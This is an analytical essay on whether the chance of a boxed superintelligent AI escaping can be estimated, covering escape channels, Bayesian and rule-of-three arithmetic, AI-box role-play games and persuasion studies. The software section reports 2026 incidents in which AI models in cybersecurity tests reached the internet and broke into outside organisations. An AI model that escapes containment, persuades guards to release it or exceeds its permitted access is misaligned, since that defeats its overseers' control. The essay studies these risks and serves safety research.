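# Can the chance that a boxed superintelligent AI escapes be estimated?

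## What is being estimated, and why people doubt that it can be

AI boxing means running an artificial intelligence in isolation, so that it can affect the outside world only through channels its operators permit, or not at all. In the Alignment Forum wiki entry *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Bloom and Multicore describe boxing as a frequent proposal for making even an unfriendly AI harmless, but they do not regard long-term confinement as likely. Most of the worry is about superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has boxed a superintelligence, so there are no cases of one escaping or staying confined. People still make claims about how likely escape would be, and these claims are partly about undiscovered laws of physics. Whether such claims can be meaningful estimates is at least as much a question for epistemology, the theory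 of knowledge, as for engineering.

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter's *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) places a learning AI in a sealed room that is closed to all "known ways that information can traverse space". The AI researcher Michael Cohen announced the paper on the forum LessWrong in his post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019). A commenter there would not trust such a room with a superintelligence, because the unknown unknowns were too big a factor. Cohen answered that he would feel fine relying on a proof that some action is physically impossible, since that did not seem to him like trying to outsmart an AI. The commenter replied that nobody can prove a thing physically impossible, "only that it is impossible under some model of physics". Engineers can ordinarily ignore that distinction, but perhaps not with a superintelligence, because it would quite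 likely understand the physics better than they do.

Cohen agreed, but wrote that one can still assign a probability to roughly this statement: under the true laws of physics, an isolated person or computer with a given budget of energy and power cannot send information by any route not on the list. He thought this "extremely likely" for reasonable budgets, so a proof that relied on it would still be useful. Neither he nor the commenter, who suspected the opposite, gave a figure.

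### The event and the routes to it

Two people can give the same probability of "escape" and mean different events. One might mean a single leaked message, and the other a working copy of the AI on somebody else's computer. They might also be thinking of different periods, and an AI has more chances to escape in a decade than in a day. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of ways in which AI could end civilization, gives a similar warning about estimates of extinction: unless the time horizon, the assumptions about deployment and the endpoint are clear, "apparent precision can obscure substantial differences between assessments".

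It also matters whether the number supposes that the AI tries to get out. Leaving accidents aside,

$$P(\text{escape}) = P(\text{attempt}) \times P(\text{escape} \mid \text{attempt}).$$

Cohen and colleagues work mainly on the first factor, the chance that the AI tries to escape. Their AI picks actions only to maximize the reward it receives before anyone opens the room, so it gains nothing by influencing the outside world. As the commenter saw, the box does not have to be perfect if the AI has no incentive to leave. The argument about physics concerns the second factor, the chance that an AI that tries to escape will succeed.

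A channel is any route by which a boxed AI could affect the outside. It is convenient to sort the routes into four: people (the AI persuades or deceives somebody with access), software (it exploits a flaw in the programs around it), known physics (it sends a signal that established theory allows and the builders overlooked) and unknown physics (it uses an effect that no present theory describes). Write $A_k$ for the event that the AI escapes by a route that makes use of channel $k$. Every escape uses at least one channel, so

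$$P(\text{escape}) \le P(A_{\text{people}}) + P(A_{\text{software}}) + P(A_{\text{known}}) + P(A_{\text{unknown}}).$$

The sum of the terms is an upper bound on the chance of escape, because it counts an escape that uses two channels twice. The largest term is a lower bound. Suppose, for illustration, that the terms are 1 in 20 for people, 1 in 100 for software, 1 in 10,000 for known physics and 1 in a million for unknown physics. The total chance is then between 5% and about 6%, and unknown physics barely affects it. As the builders reduce the other three terms, a larger share of the remaining risk comes from unknown physics, which they understand least. If they cut each of those three to 1 in a million, the upper bound falls to 4 in a million, and unknown physics accounts for a quarter of it.

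$A_k$ should include every escape that uses channel $k$, even if the escape also needs another channel. The commenter pointed out that an unknown effect might "couple to some other channel". A route that needs both a faint physical effect and a careless person belongs in both terms, and an estimator who considers only single-channel escapes will miss it and set the ceiling too low. The ceiling also depends on all four numbers, so if nobody can put an upper limit on the term for unknown physics, the sum puts no useful limit on the total.

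There is no direct evidence for any channel, because no one has observed a boxed superintelligence escape or fail to escape, but the gap in evidence is much wider for some channels than for others. For people, Bloom and Multicore describe games played over text chat, in which one person plays the AI and another plays a guard. Eliezer Yudkowsky ran five of these games and Justin Corwin ran twenty-six, and the guards let the "AI" out in many but not all of them. However, no player had superhuman powers of persuasion. For software, there is a long record of flaws and break-ins, but nearly all of it comes from attackers who fall well short of superintelligence. For known physics, engineers can use well-tested laws to calculate how much of a signal gets through a wall, but they can't be sure they have thought of every arrangement of matter that a cleverer engineer would think of.

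Unknown physics is different because nobody can name an instance of it to look for. Once somebody can describe an effect well enough to test for it, it is part of known physics. Cohen went further in the thread, conceding that if the AI discovered a new way to send information, people outside could not detect the signals because they would not know that such signals existed. So even a box that had apparently held for years would be weaker evidence of containment than it seems.

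### Three things that go by the name of probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* discusses what everyday probability claims mean, such as a 30% chance of rain tomorrow or a probability of roughly 0.0004 that a radium atom decays in one year. Three answers need to be kept separate here.

A probability can be an observed frequency. Out of ten million radium atoms, about 4,000 decay in a year, and physicists can count the decays. Insurers similarly estimate a new customer's chance of an accident from the accident rate among similar past drivers. Those past drivers are the reference class, the set of cases from which one takes a frequency to apply to a new case. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, note that no reference class is ever clearly correct, even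 for car accidents, but that for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by only 20% or so.

A probability can also come from a tested model. Nobody has observed a civilization-ending asteroid strike, but astronomers can credibly estimate the risk of one. As Narayanan and Kapoor explain, astronomers have recorded thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can extrapolate to large ones. This works because the physics is the same for small and large impacts.

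Finally, a probability can be a credence, a person's degree of belief expressed as a number. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (2026) says that frequencies are insufficient for uncertainty that comes from lack of knowledge, and that risk scientists often suggest subjective probabilities instead, to be read as statements of what an assessor believes given what they know. It recommends using comparisons with coins and dice to fix what such a number means. Someone whose credence in escape is one in a million should find an escape about as surprising as twenty heads in a row from a fair coin.

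Cohen's statement about the true laws of physics can only have a probability of this last kind. The laws do not vary from one trial to the next, so there is no frequency to observe, and nobody has a tested model of what physicists have yet to find. The hypothesis that some effect outside present theory would let a signal out is a catch-all, covering whatever nobody has yet thought of. The software term in the sum may rest on counts of past failures, and the known-physics term on a calculation, to which one must add the chance that the calculation is wrong. But once somebody adds a bare credence to these terms, the total is also that person's credence.

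### How evidence should move a credence

Credences are personal, but there is a rule for revising them. In the odds form that Arbital's *Bayes' rule* recommends as one of the more convenient, it reads

$$\frac{P(H \mid e)}{P(\text{not-}H \mid e)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not-}H)} \times \frac{P(e \mid H)}{P(e \mid \text{not-}H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is the prior odds, which is the probability of the hypothesis $H$ divided by the probability of its denial, before considering the evidence $e$. The second is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable the evidence is if $H$ is true as it is if $H$ is false.

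An example in course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare assumes that Marfan syndrome affects 1 person in 15,000, so the prior odds are 1 to 14,999. A particular eye feature occurs in 70% of people with the syndrome and 7% of people without it, which gives a likelihood ratio of 10. When a doctor finds the feature, the odds rise tenfold, to about 1 to 1,500, so the patient still almost certainly does not have the syndrome, even though the evidence is strong.

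In the medical case, the prior and the likelihood ratio both come from counting patients. Someone estimating the chance of escape through unknown physics has to supply both by judgement, and the evidence often changes the estimate little. Suppose a team of physicists inspects the box and finds no leak. They would report the same thing whether the box was sound or its only leak ran through physics they don't know, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the credence barely changes. The same inspection might be much more informative about leaks through known physics. Shared evidence also doesn't by itself bring people's odds closer together. Two people who accept the same likelihood ratio multiply their odds by the same factor, so if one person's odds start out a thousand times the other's, they stay a thousand times the other's.

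### Is refusing a number evasion, or is giving one pretence?

People who argue about these numbers tend to mix up whether anyone can give a number, how good that number is, and whether people who give different numbers can come to agree. The answers to these questions can differ. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that people's estimates of that risk, which is a broader event than escape from a box, ranged from 0% to 100%. Kauk put the same survey question to 241 language models. Every model gave a number, and the numbers were much closer together than people's are, with the middle 90% between 3.5% and 15.8%. This agreement doesn't show that 10% is a good estimate, since models that learned from much the same text may share its mistakes.

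The blogger Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* that refusing to give a probability is evasion. He points out that everybody accepts calling an unprecedented event "unlikely". But humans are very unlikely to reach either Pluto or the Andromeda galaxy by 2050, and only reaching Andromeda would require overturning apparently ironclad physical law. Using adverbs to mark that difference, he argues, produces a worse version of a percentage scale. He also argues that giving a probability doesn't imply knowledge. A fair coin, a coin with a bias in an unknown direction and a wholly mysterious process with two possible outcomes all get 50%, because the figure describes the balance between outcomes and leaves open how much one knows. Alexander grants that people should hold probabilities about AI more lightly than most, but still thinks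 a probability is the best way to express a lightly held opinion.

The 2019 exchange supports Alexander's point about language. Cohen's "extremely likely" and the commenter's "too big a factor" might express the same probability. If both thought there was one chance in a thousand that another way to send information exists, Cohen could fairly call its absence extremely likely, and the commenter could fairly call the risk intolerable. They would then be disagreeing about how much risk to accept, but they couldn't discover that without giving figures. Alexander's other main argument, that good forecasters are calibrated, so events they put at 17% happen about 17% of the time, applies less well here. Their record comes from questions such as impeachments, where the outcome becomes known and the forecast can be scored. That record is weak evidence for the accuracy of a one-in-a-million estimate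 about physics nobody has thought of.

The opposing view has a strict version and a moderate one. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of opinions about AI risk, records two speakers whose reasoning includes the strict premise that "valid probability estimates require prior occurrences and known mechanisms". This is too strict, since it would rule out estimating the chance that a rocket with a new kind of engine fails on its first flight. Narayanan and Kapoor hold the moderate version. They do not object in principle to probabilities for unique events, and they accept forecasting of AI catastrophe as an academic activity. But they argue that a forecaster who wants to persuade a sceptic needs a reference class or a well-grounded theory, and that existential risk from AI has neither, which leaves only "feelings dressed up as numbers". People may trust a figure with a decimal point as if it came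 from insurance tables or asteroid counts, and a government may then use it to justify restricting people's freedom. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a forecaster with a good model would have to guess at the end, because no model gives the probability that it is itself wrong. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) also finds no standardized method behind estimates of this risk.

A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay asked how, if the forecasts are unreliable, they can be confident that restricting AI development is unnecessary and likely to make matters worse. The objection is a good one, and it applies to boxes too, because anyone who switches on a boxed superintelligence has treated the chance of escape as small enough, even if nobody wrote down an estimate. But the objection doesn't provide the grounds that Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. For software, an estimator can partly provide them with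 records of past failures and an account of how failures would differ with a stronger attacker. For unknown physics, the estimator has no obvious reference class and no tested model, and has to explain what the number is based on besides a feeling.

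## What can be learned about an event that has never happened

If an event repeatedly fails to happen, that gives a little information about how often it happens, and statisticians can calculate how much. No such record exists for boxed superintelligences, but the same arithmetic can be used to work out how much one would help. It also applies to existing records of prisoners, computer systems and people under pressure to change their minds.

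### What a clean record supports

Suppose a box has run $n$ times without an escape. In the eighteenth century Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how sure anyone can be that the sun will rise tomorrow, and his answer, the rule of succession, also covers this case. Laplace assumed that before the first trial every value of the unknown chance $p$ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. If the chance is $p$, the probability of $n$ clean trials is $(1-p)^n$. The probability of an escape on the next trial is then the average of $p$, weighted by how well each value fits the record:

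$$\frac{\int_0^1 p(1-p)^n\,dp}{\int_0^1 (1-p)^n\,dp} = \frac{1/[(n+1)(n+2)]}{1/(n+1)} = \frac{1}{n+2}.$$

After 1,000 clean trials this comes to 1/1,002, or just under 0.1%. With no trials it is 1/2, which is just the starting assumption. A common alternative starts with more weight on values near 0 and 1 and gives $0.5/(n+1)$, about half as much for a long record. Neither starting point suits a box whose builders did everything they could to make $p$ tiny. Someone with good reasons to expect a tiny $p$ should start much lower, but then most of the reassurance comes from those reasons and not from the record.

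The rule of three does without a prior. It answers a different question, which is how large $p$ could be before a clean record became surprising. Setting $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ and taking logarithms gives $n\ln(1-p) \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 1,000 trials without an escape, the 95% upper bound on $p$, the chance of escape per trial, is 0.3%. If $p$ were higher, a series of 1,000 trials would include at least one escape at least 95% of the time. The bound alone does not justify being 95% sure that $p$ is below 0.3%, because that would also require a prior for $p$.

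Bounding the chance of escape at one in a million per trial takes about three million trials without an escape. If a trial lasts a day, that means running one box for about 8,200 years, or a thousand boxes for eight years. The test is also dangerous, because a box whose true chance of escape is exactly one in a million per trial has a 95% chance of letting out at least one superintelligence over three million trials. A box can pass reliably only if its chance of escape is far below one in a million, and builders who already knew it was that low would have little need for the test.

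Both formulas assume that $p$ is the same in every trial and that one outcome does not affect another. If 1,500 people take a drug and none has a bad reaction, doctors can put the rate below 1 in 500 for similar people on a similar dose, but they can't assume the same rate for a dose ten times as strong. Likewise, a thousand runs in which a weak AI didn't escape can't be used to estimate the chance that a superintelligence would. Repeating a run with the same AI in the same box also adds little evidence. If the box has a flaw that this AI is unable to find, it will fail to find it every time, so a thousand runs are closer to one trial. A run in which the AI never tried to get out is evidence about how likely it is to try, but not about whether an attempt would succeed.

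### Escapes missing from the record

A clean record means only that no escape was *detected*. If observers notice an escape with probability $d$, the chance of a detected escape in one trial is $pd$, and the bound on $p$ becomes $3/(nd)$. With 1,000 clean trials and a one-in-ten chance of noticing an escape, the bound rises from 0.3% to 3%. For a signal sent through unknown physics, $d$ might be practically zero, as Cohen conceded in the LessWrong thread. The bound would then be above 1, so the record would put no limit on the risk.

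Some writers on catastrophic risk see a related problem with events that nobody survives. However high the true rate of such events, people can never find one in their own history, because nobody would be left to look. These writers call the unobservable histories the anthropic shadow, and some conclude that nobody should trust historical estimates of events that would certainly have killed everyone. For boxes, the argument would imply that even a century without a recorded escape should not reassure us, because nobody would have survived a fatal escape to record it.

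This conclusion doesn't follow. Someone who eats an unfamiliar mushroom and wakes up the next morning has learned that it probably isn't deadly, although they could not have woken up to learn the opposite. The mathematics agrees. Suppose dangerous events occur at a rate $\lambda$ per century over $T$ centuries, and each has a 10% chance of ending all life. Given that life survived, the expected number of events on record is only $0.9\lambda T$, because the fatal ones can't be on it. Anyone reasoning from the survivors' record alone should therefore scale the observed rate up by a ninth, and so far the argument from the anthropic shadow is correct. But survival is evidence as well. Its probability is $e^{-0.1\lambda T}$, which falls as the rate rises. The probability of surviving and finding $k$ events on record is

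$$e^{-0.1\lambda T} \times \frac{e^{-0.9\lambda T}(0.9\lambda T)^k}{k!} \;\propto\; e^{-\lambda T}(\lambda T)^k.$$

Apart from a constant, this is the same as the likelihood for $k$ completely harmless events. The two corrections cancel, so the observed rate is as good a guide as it would be for any other kind of event. Even if every escape is fatal, so that $k$ is zero, the rule of three holds unchanged.

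The argument depends on whether people may count their own survival as evidence. If they must take it for granted, a clean record has probability 1 under every hypothesis, and they learn nothing from it. But then someone who eats an unfamiliar mushroom and survives also learns nothing about whether it was deadly, which is hard to believe.

### Which past cases count

Since no superintelligence has ever been boxed, an estimator can look to similar cases instead. This raises the reference class problem, which Hájek, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, says occurs whenever an event can be classified in several ways and its probability changes with the classification. He argues that all the main interpretations of probability face a version of it, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, although philosophers usually treat it as a difficulty for the view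 that probabilities are frequencies. Someone who treats the chance of escape as a degree of belief therefore still has to decide which features of the case matter. The first boxed superintelligence would also be an individual case, and *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools cannot solve the problem for individual cases, though they can reduce it for someone making many predictions at once.

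Defenders of boxing most naturally compare it to prison. In an online argument in 2010, one defender pointed out that prisons usually hold, even though prisoners often outnumber their guards and may be cleverer. An opponent asked how effective the first prison was, since that would be the equivalent case. The defender answered that a box would not be like a first prison, because engineers can test the parts separately, try the system at small scale and use machines as guards.

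The question about the first prison is a good one, because the first attempt to box a superintelligence would also have no record behind it. But the builders of the first prison knew roughly what people can do, such as how high they can climb and how long they take to dig. Testing a box's parts separately gives its builders some knowledge of this sort about the box, but not about the AI inside it. The prison comparison has another weakness, which nobody raised in the 2010 exchange. Societies tolerate occasional escapes because the police can catch an escaped prisoner, so "usually hold" is a high standard for a prison but might be a very poor one for a superintelligence. Even someone who accepted the comparison completely would still put the chance of escape far above one in a million.

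The most thorough attempt to collect reference classes for advanced AI concerns broader events than escape. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff looks for past cases that bear on whether a superhuman AI would drive humanity extinct or take over the resources people now control. Depending on how the classes are chosen and combined, the estimated chance of extinction by 2070 ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and the measure of takeover ranges from 5% to 60%. Some single classes have even wider ranges, such as serious product defects, with rates from about two in ten billion to 58.5%.

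One of the calculations shows how such spreads come from the choice of reference class, even when the fossil evidence stays the same. About half of the species of very large animals died out soon after humans arrived. If the class is humans alone, a newly intelligent species therefore eliminates 50% of the others. But there are eight species of great ape, and as far as Freitas-Groff knows, the other seven have caused no extinctions, so the average for great apes is 6.25%. For the roughly 450 species of primate, it is 0.11%.

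Freitas-Groff also applies the $0.5/(n+1)$ formula to inventions that might have looked threatening in advance, none of which has caused human extinction. The estimates range from 0.6%, which corresponds to about eighty trials without an extinction, to 6.3%, which corresponds to about seven. Most of this gap probably arises because Freitas-Groff counts inventions both singly and by category. Applying even a fixed formula to a record with no extinctions therefore requires deciding what counts as one trial.

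Critics call this approach "reference-class tennis", in which each side proposes its favourite class and both end up arguing from intuition. Freitas-Groff finds the objection informative but not very damaging. He argues that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread suggests a reasonable range, and that people can see which comparison they must accept to get a high or low number. The last point seems right. Someone very worried about AI probably puts a lot of weight on what humans did to other animals. But Freitas-Groff weights the classes partly by intuition, so the averages would do little to persuade sceptics such as Narayanan and Kapoor, who deny that AI catastrophe has a usable class. Escape from a box is even harder to estimate this way, because none of the collected classes involves a container.

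### People as the way out

The role-played games bear more directly on boxes. Yudkowsky began them in 2002, in answer to people who said that no AI could talk them into releasing it. He played the AI over a private chat channel, first against Nathan Russell, who would have received $10 for keeping the AI in the box, and then against David McFadzean, who would have received $20. Both let the AI out. McFadzean lasted longer than the agreed minimum of two hours, and Yudkowsky (2002) estimated that the game took about four. Yudkowsky's *Shut up and do the impossible!* describes three later games, which he played after people started offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and then stopped.

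That makes three releases in five games. The games were not independent trials of one fixed chance, but even if they had been, a 95% interval for that chance would run from about 15% to about 95%. After the first two games, Yudkowsky's policy was to play only against people who favoured boxing and could not imagine being persuaded, but by his own account the later opponents seemed merely curious. In 2013 a LessWrong user called Tuxedage won once as the AI and believed this to be the only win by anyone except Yudkowsky, which is hard to reconcile with the reports of Justin Corwin's twenty-six games. It seems that nobody kept a full list. Tuxedage then played against two more guards to find out whether the win had been luck, and lost to both, according to Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3*.

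The rules that Yudkowsky wrote down after the second game make some things easier for the AI than a real box would, and others harder. They help the AI by requiring the guard to talk for at least two hours, to decide alone, and to accept whatever results the AI player invents for any test of the AI's claims. But the AI player is only human, may not bribe the guard with anything real, and does not win by tricking the guard into a release. The guard also knows that nothing terrible will happen if the AI gets out, and nobody can say how much difference that makes.

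Players keep the conversations secret. In an email, Yudkowsky (2002) explained that he did not want readers of a transcript to say that they "wouldn't have been convinced by that". Secrecy is a reasonable way to prevent false confidence, but it makes the games weaker evidence. Outsiders can't judge whether the winning arguments would move a guard who believed the danger was real, and they can't rule out collusion. The two losses at high stakes are some evidence against collusion, since a player who had fixed the earlier games would have been foolish to play those two. Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", but they are enough to refute the claim that people who can't imagine being talked round never will be, because a human talked round some such people in an evening. The games don't show how often that would happen or whether a superintelligence would succeed every time.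 They also test only human guards, so they have no bearing on a box without one.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) have since measured AI persuasion properly in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, which reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and could win bonuses of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and the AIs moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters. In the last experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation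 by 6.6 pence, and AIs raised it by 21.3 pence.

Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from volume. It wrote 294-word replies almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had trained against it disappeared. A superintelligence might still be more persuasive than those debaters under the same limits, but no experiment on present models can establish that. The effect also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points five to ten months later. That fading would matter in an election, but it is little reassurance about a guard, because one wrong decision is enough to let the AI out.

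Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested how well an AI persuades people when it has to wait for a chance to raise the subject. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their existing view of universal basic income, but only when the subject could come up naturally. The other groups had an ordinary chatbot, and at the end one of these groups had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to change their minds. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In terms of support for a specific monthly payment, these effects are about 1 and 21 percentage points, and the first is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The main obstacle to covert persuasion was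 a lack of opportunities, since 40% of that group never had a conversation in which the chatbot mentioned basic income, even after the researchers changed the platform to encourage talk about economics.

For a box, then, a lot depends on what its staff talk to the AI about. A guard whose job is to hear the AI's case for release resembles the people in the open conversation. A technician who reads its answers to chemistry questions is more like someone in the covert group, at least while the AI has to avoid suspicion. Neither experiment asked anyone to break a rule they had promised to keep, and shifting average opinion by 13 points is different from getting a particular person to do something forbidden. These results are a good reason to raise one's estimate of the chance of escape through people, but they don't supply a figure for it.

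### Software as the way out

Secure computer systems are probably the best reference class for the software channel, and in 2026 several AI models reached systems outside the environments that were supposed to contain them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of an isolated test and reach another company's systems. Anthropic then checked 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model had reached the internet and broken into real organizations. A misconfiguration had left those tests connected to the internet, although the models had been told they had no access. In August Meta confirmed a similar case, which the testing company involved said "did not involve a sandbox escape"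 (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*).

It is not obvious whether these cases count as escapes. Fortune (2026) grouped all three companies' cases together and described Anthropic's models as exploiting weaknesses in their test environments. Anthropic says that its models went through an open connection and that only OpenAI's broke through a barrier. A separate case in a British government test is even harder to count as an escape because, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

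Calculating a frequency from these cases raises the reference class problem. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. By September Anthropic had found a fourth incident, for a total of seven runs, and had searched roughly 481 million transcripts, many of them from work unrelated to hacking. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million. The second figure is rough because the transcripts are not all separate runs, but the two figures differ by a factor of nearly 3,000, almost entirely because of what the denominator includes. The first search had also missed the fourth incident, and the two affected organizations that Anthropic reached first had not noticed the intrusions themselves, so the chance of detection was clearly well below 1.

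Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended. If so, they are weak evidence that a current model can break out of a properly closed system, and OpenAI's case is much stronger evidence. Anthropic's and Meta's cases do indicate that competent organizations can believe a system is closed when it isn't. There is also evidence about whether an AI would try to escape. In a simulated repeat of one incident, the Claude model that had behaved worst took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. An estimator should raise the software term for boxes that busy people set up and nobody checks thoroughly, and should not assume that the AI will stay inside when it finds an opening.

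None of this helps much with a box that really is sealed, with no network connection and no guard for the AI to talk to. One hypothesis is that a superintelligence could get a signal out of such a box by some route its builders overlooked, and the other is that it could not. Today's models would win arguments with strangers and get out through open connections equally often under either hypothesis, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and it would stay close to 1 after a thousand more incidents of the same sort. The 2026 cases do make it more doubtful that any particular box is sealed. But if a box is sealed, there is no relevant record to count, and the estimate has to rely on an argument about what is physically possible.

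## When an argument says escape is impossible: the chance that the argument is wrong

A safety argument leads from stated assumptions to the conclusion that escape is impossible or extremely unlikely. But people sometimes get an assumption or a step wrong, and when the stated chance of escape is one in a billion, or zero, the chance of such a mistake is easily larger. Cohen and the commenter disagreed about how much this possibility of error reduces the worth of a proof about the sealed room.

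### Adding the chance of a flaw

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out how to allow for such mistakes. They write $X$ for the catastrophe and $A$ for the statement that the argument is sound. A risk report supplies $P(X \mid A)$, the chance of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. Its readers want $P(X)$, and the axioms of probability connect the two:

$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not-}A)\,P(\text{not-}A).$$

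Suppose a report puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. The reader also thinks the catastrophe would be unlikely even then, and puts that at 1 in 1,000 too. The total is

$$P(X) \approx 10^{-9} \times 0.999 + 10^{-3} \times 10^{-3} \approx 1.001 \times 10^{-6},$$

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about a thousand to one that the argument had been unsound. A more extreme conclusion would hardly help, either. Had the report arrived at $10^{-40}$, the reader's total would fall by only a tenth of one percent.

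When an argument concludes that escape is impossible, $P(X \mid A) = 0$, so the first term disappears. The risk is then the chance that the argument is unsound multiplied by the chance of escape if it is unsound.

If an argument gives a probability of one in a billion, doubt about the argument raises the estimate, because practically any value for $P(X \mid \text{not-}A)$ will be higher. Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, doubt is as likely to lower an estimate as to raise it. For an argument that gives 10%, the correction might only change the estimate to 10.001%, so nobody would bother to make it.

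### How often arguments fail

Ord and colleagues distinguish failures of theory, model and calculation. When astronomers estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, the theory is the law of gravity, and the model is the set of bodies, positions, speeds and masses to which they apply it. The calculation works out what follows. A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly true, only adequate, meaning accurate enough for the purpose. Newton's mechanics is adequate for asteroids but not for electrons in atoms. If $T$ and $M$ stand for an adequate theory and model and $C$ for a correct calculation, and if slips in calculation are equally likely whatever the theory and model, then

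$$P(A) = P(T)\,P(M \mid T)\,P(C).$$

For a box, the theory is the physics its builders rely on, the model is their description of the actual room and everything in it, and the calculation gives the amount of signal that could get out.

Of the three, calculation errors are the easiest to count. Ord and colleagues found no statistics on slips in risk assessments, so they turned to hospitals, where people also have strong reasons to get sums right. Studies found errors in roughly 5% of drug administrations, and between 15% and 40% of those were dose errors, for a dose error rate of 1% to 2%. Risk analysts are probably better at arithmetic and have more time to check it, but their error rate is perhaps not many orders of magnitude lower. Ord and colleagues settle on about one mistake per thousand simple calculations, and a long argument contains many calculations.

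They give examples of failed models and theories, but no failure rate. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but the actual yield was 15. They understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7, one of the ingredients. Fallout from the test killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that it was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactivity supplies additional heat. This was a failure of theory, which Kelvin could not have found by rechecking his work.

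Ord and colleagues use retractions of published papers as a rough guide to the total chance that an argument is wrong. Journals in a large biomedical database had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this range as a lower bound because many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. But people may check a safety argument far more thoroughly than an ordinary biomedical paper when lives depend on it. One in a thousand is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on the choice of published papers as the reference class and is not a measured failure rate for safety arguments.

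### What remains if the argument fails

Counting retractions or arithmetic slips doesn't help estimate $P(X \mid \text{not-}A)$, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Ord and colleagues admit that this is generally the harder factor to evaluate, and in their example they simply suppose it is 1 in 1,000. If it were 1 in 10, the total chance of catastrophe would be 1 in 10,000, and if it were 1 in a million, the total would be 2 in a billion. These totals differ by a factor of 50,000, and choosing between them again depends on intuition.

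$P(X \mid \text{not-}A)$, the chance of escape if the argument is unsound, should be close to a person's estimate before they heard the argument, because discovering that an argument is unsound mostly puts people back where they started. It may be somewhat higher if the flaw is itself likely to be a way out. Suppose two people agree that a proof of containment has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being unsound. Before seeing it, one put the chance of escape at 1 in 2 and the other at 1 in 10,000. The proof lowers their estimates to about 1 in 2,000 and 1 in 10 million. Both have good reason to be reassured, but their estimates still differ by a factor of 5,000. A single argument with a 1 in $N$ chance of being unsound can't lower anyone's estimate by much more than a factor of $N$.

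### The collider assessments

Particle physicists have had to make safety arguments of this kind in public. Around 1999, people worried that the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven in the United States, might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter that would convert ordinary matter into strange matter on contact and eventually consume the Earth. Two groups of physicists replied with theoretical arguments and evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, which are high-energy particles from space, have hit the Moon for 4.5 billion years without destroying it, and astronomers don't see stars turning into strange matter at any significant rate. One group used the evidence from stars to derive an upper bound of 2 in 100 million on the risk over RHIC's planned ten years. The other used the Moon's survival to derive bounds that in their final form ran from 2 in 100 billion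 to 1 in 100,000, depending on its assumptions about how strangelets form and behave.

Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, argued that the physicists had misread their own bounds. The first group wrote that, on its figure, RHIC could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year runs, each with a risk of up to 2 in 100 million, so the bound allows a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time. The second group at first described a bound of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error", but withdrew the description after Kent objected. Kent also multiplied the bounds by the six billion people then alive, which gave up to 120 expected deaths under the first group's main bound and up to 60,000 under the second group's most conservative one.

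Kent did not claim that RHIC was dangerous. The bounds were only upper limits on the risk, and the evidence was all consistent with a true risk of zero, which accepted theory also implied. The criticism most relevant to boxes is that neither group quantified how confident anyone could be in the assumptions behind the bounds. They had published something like $P(X \mid A)$ without $P(A)$. *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* suggests that this omission might come naturally to scientists because in everyday research they often drop a hypothesis that has a 1% chance of being right, and lose little by it. But when the aim is to rule out a global catastrophe, even a one-in-a-million chance of error is "far from negligible".

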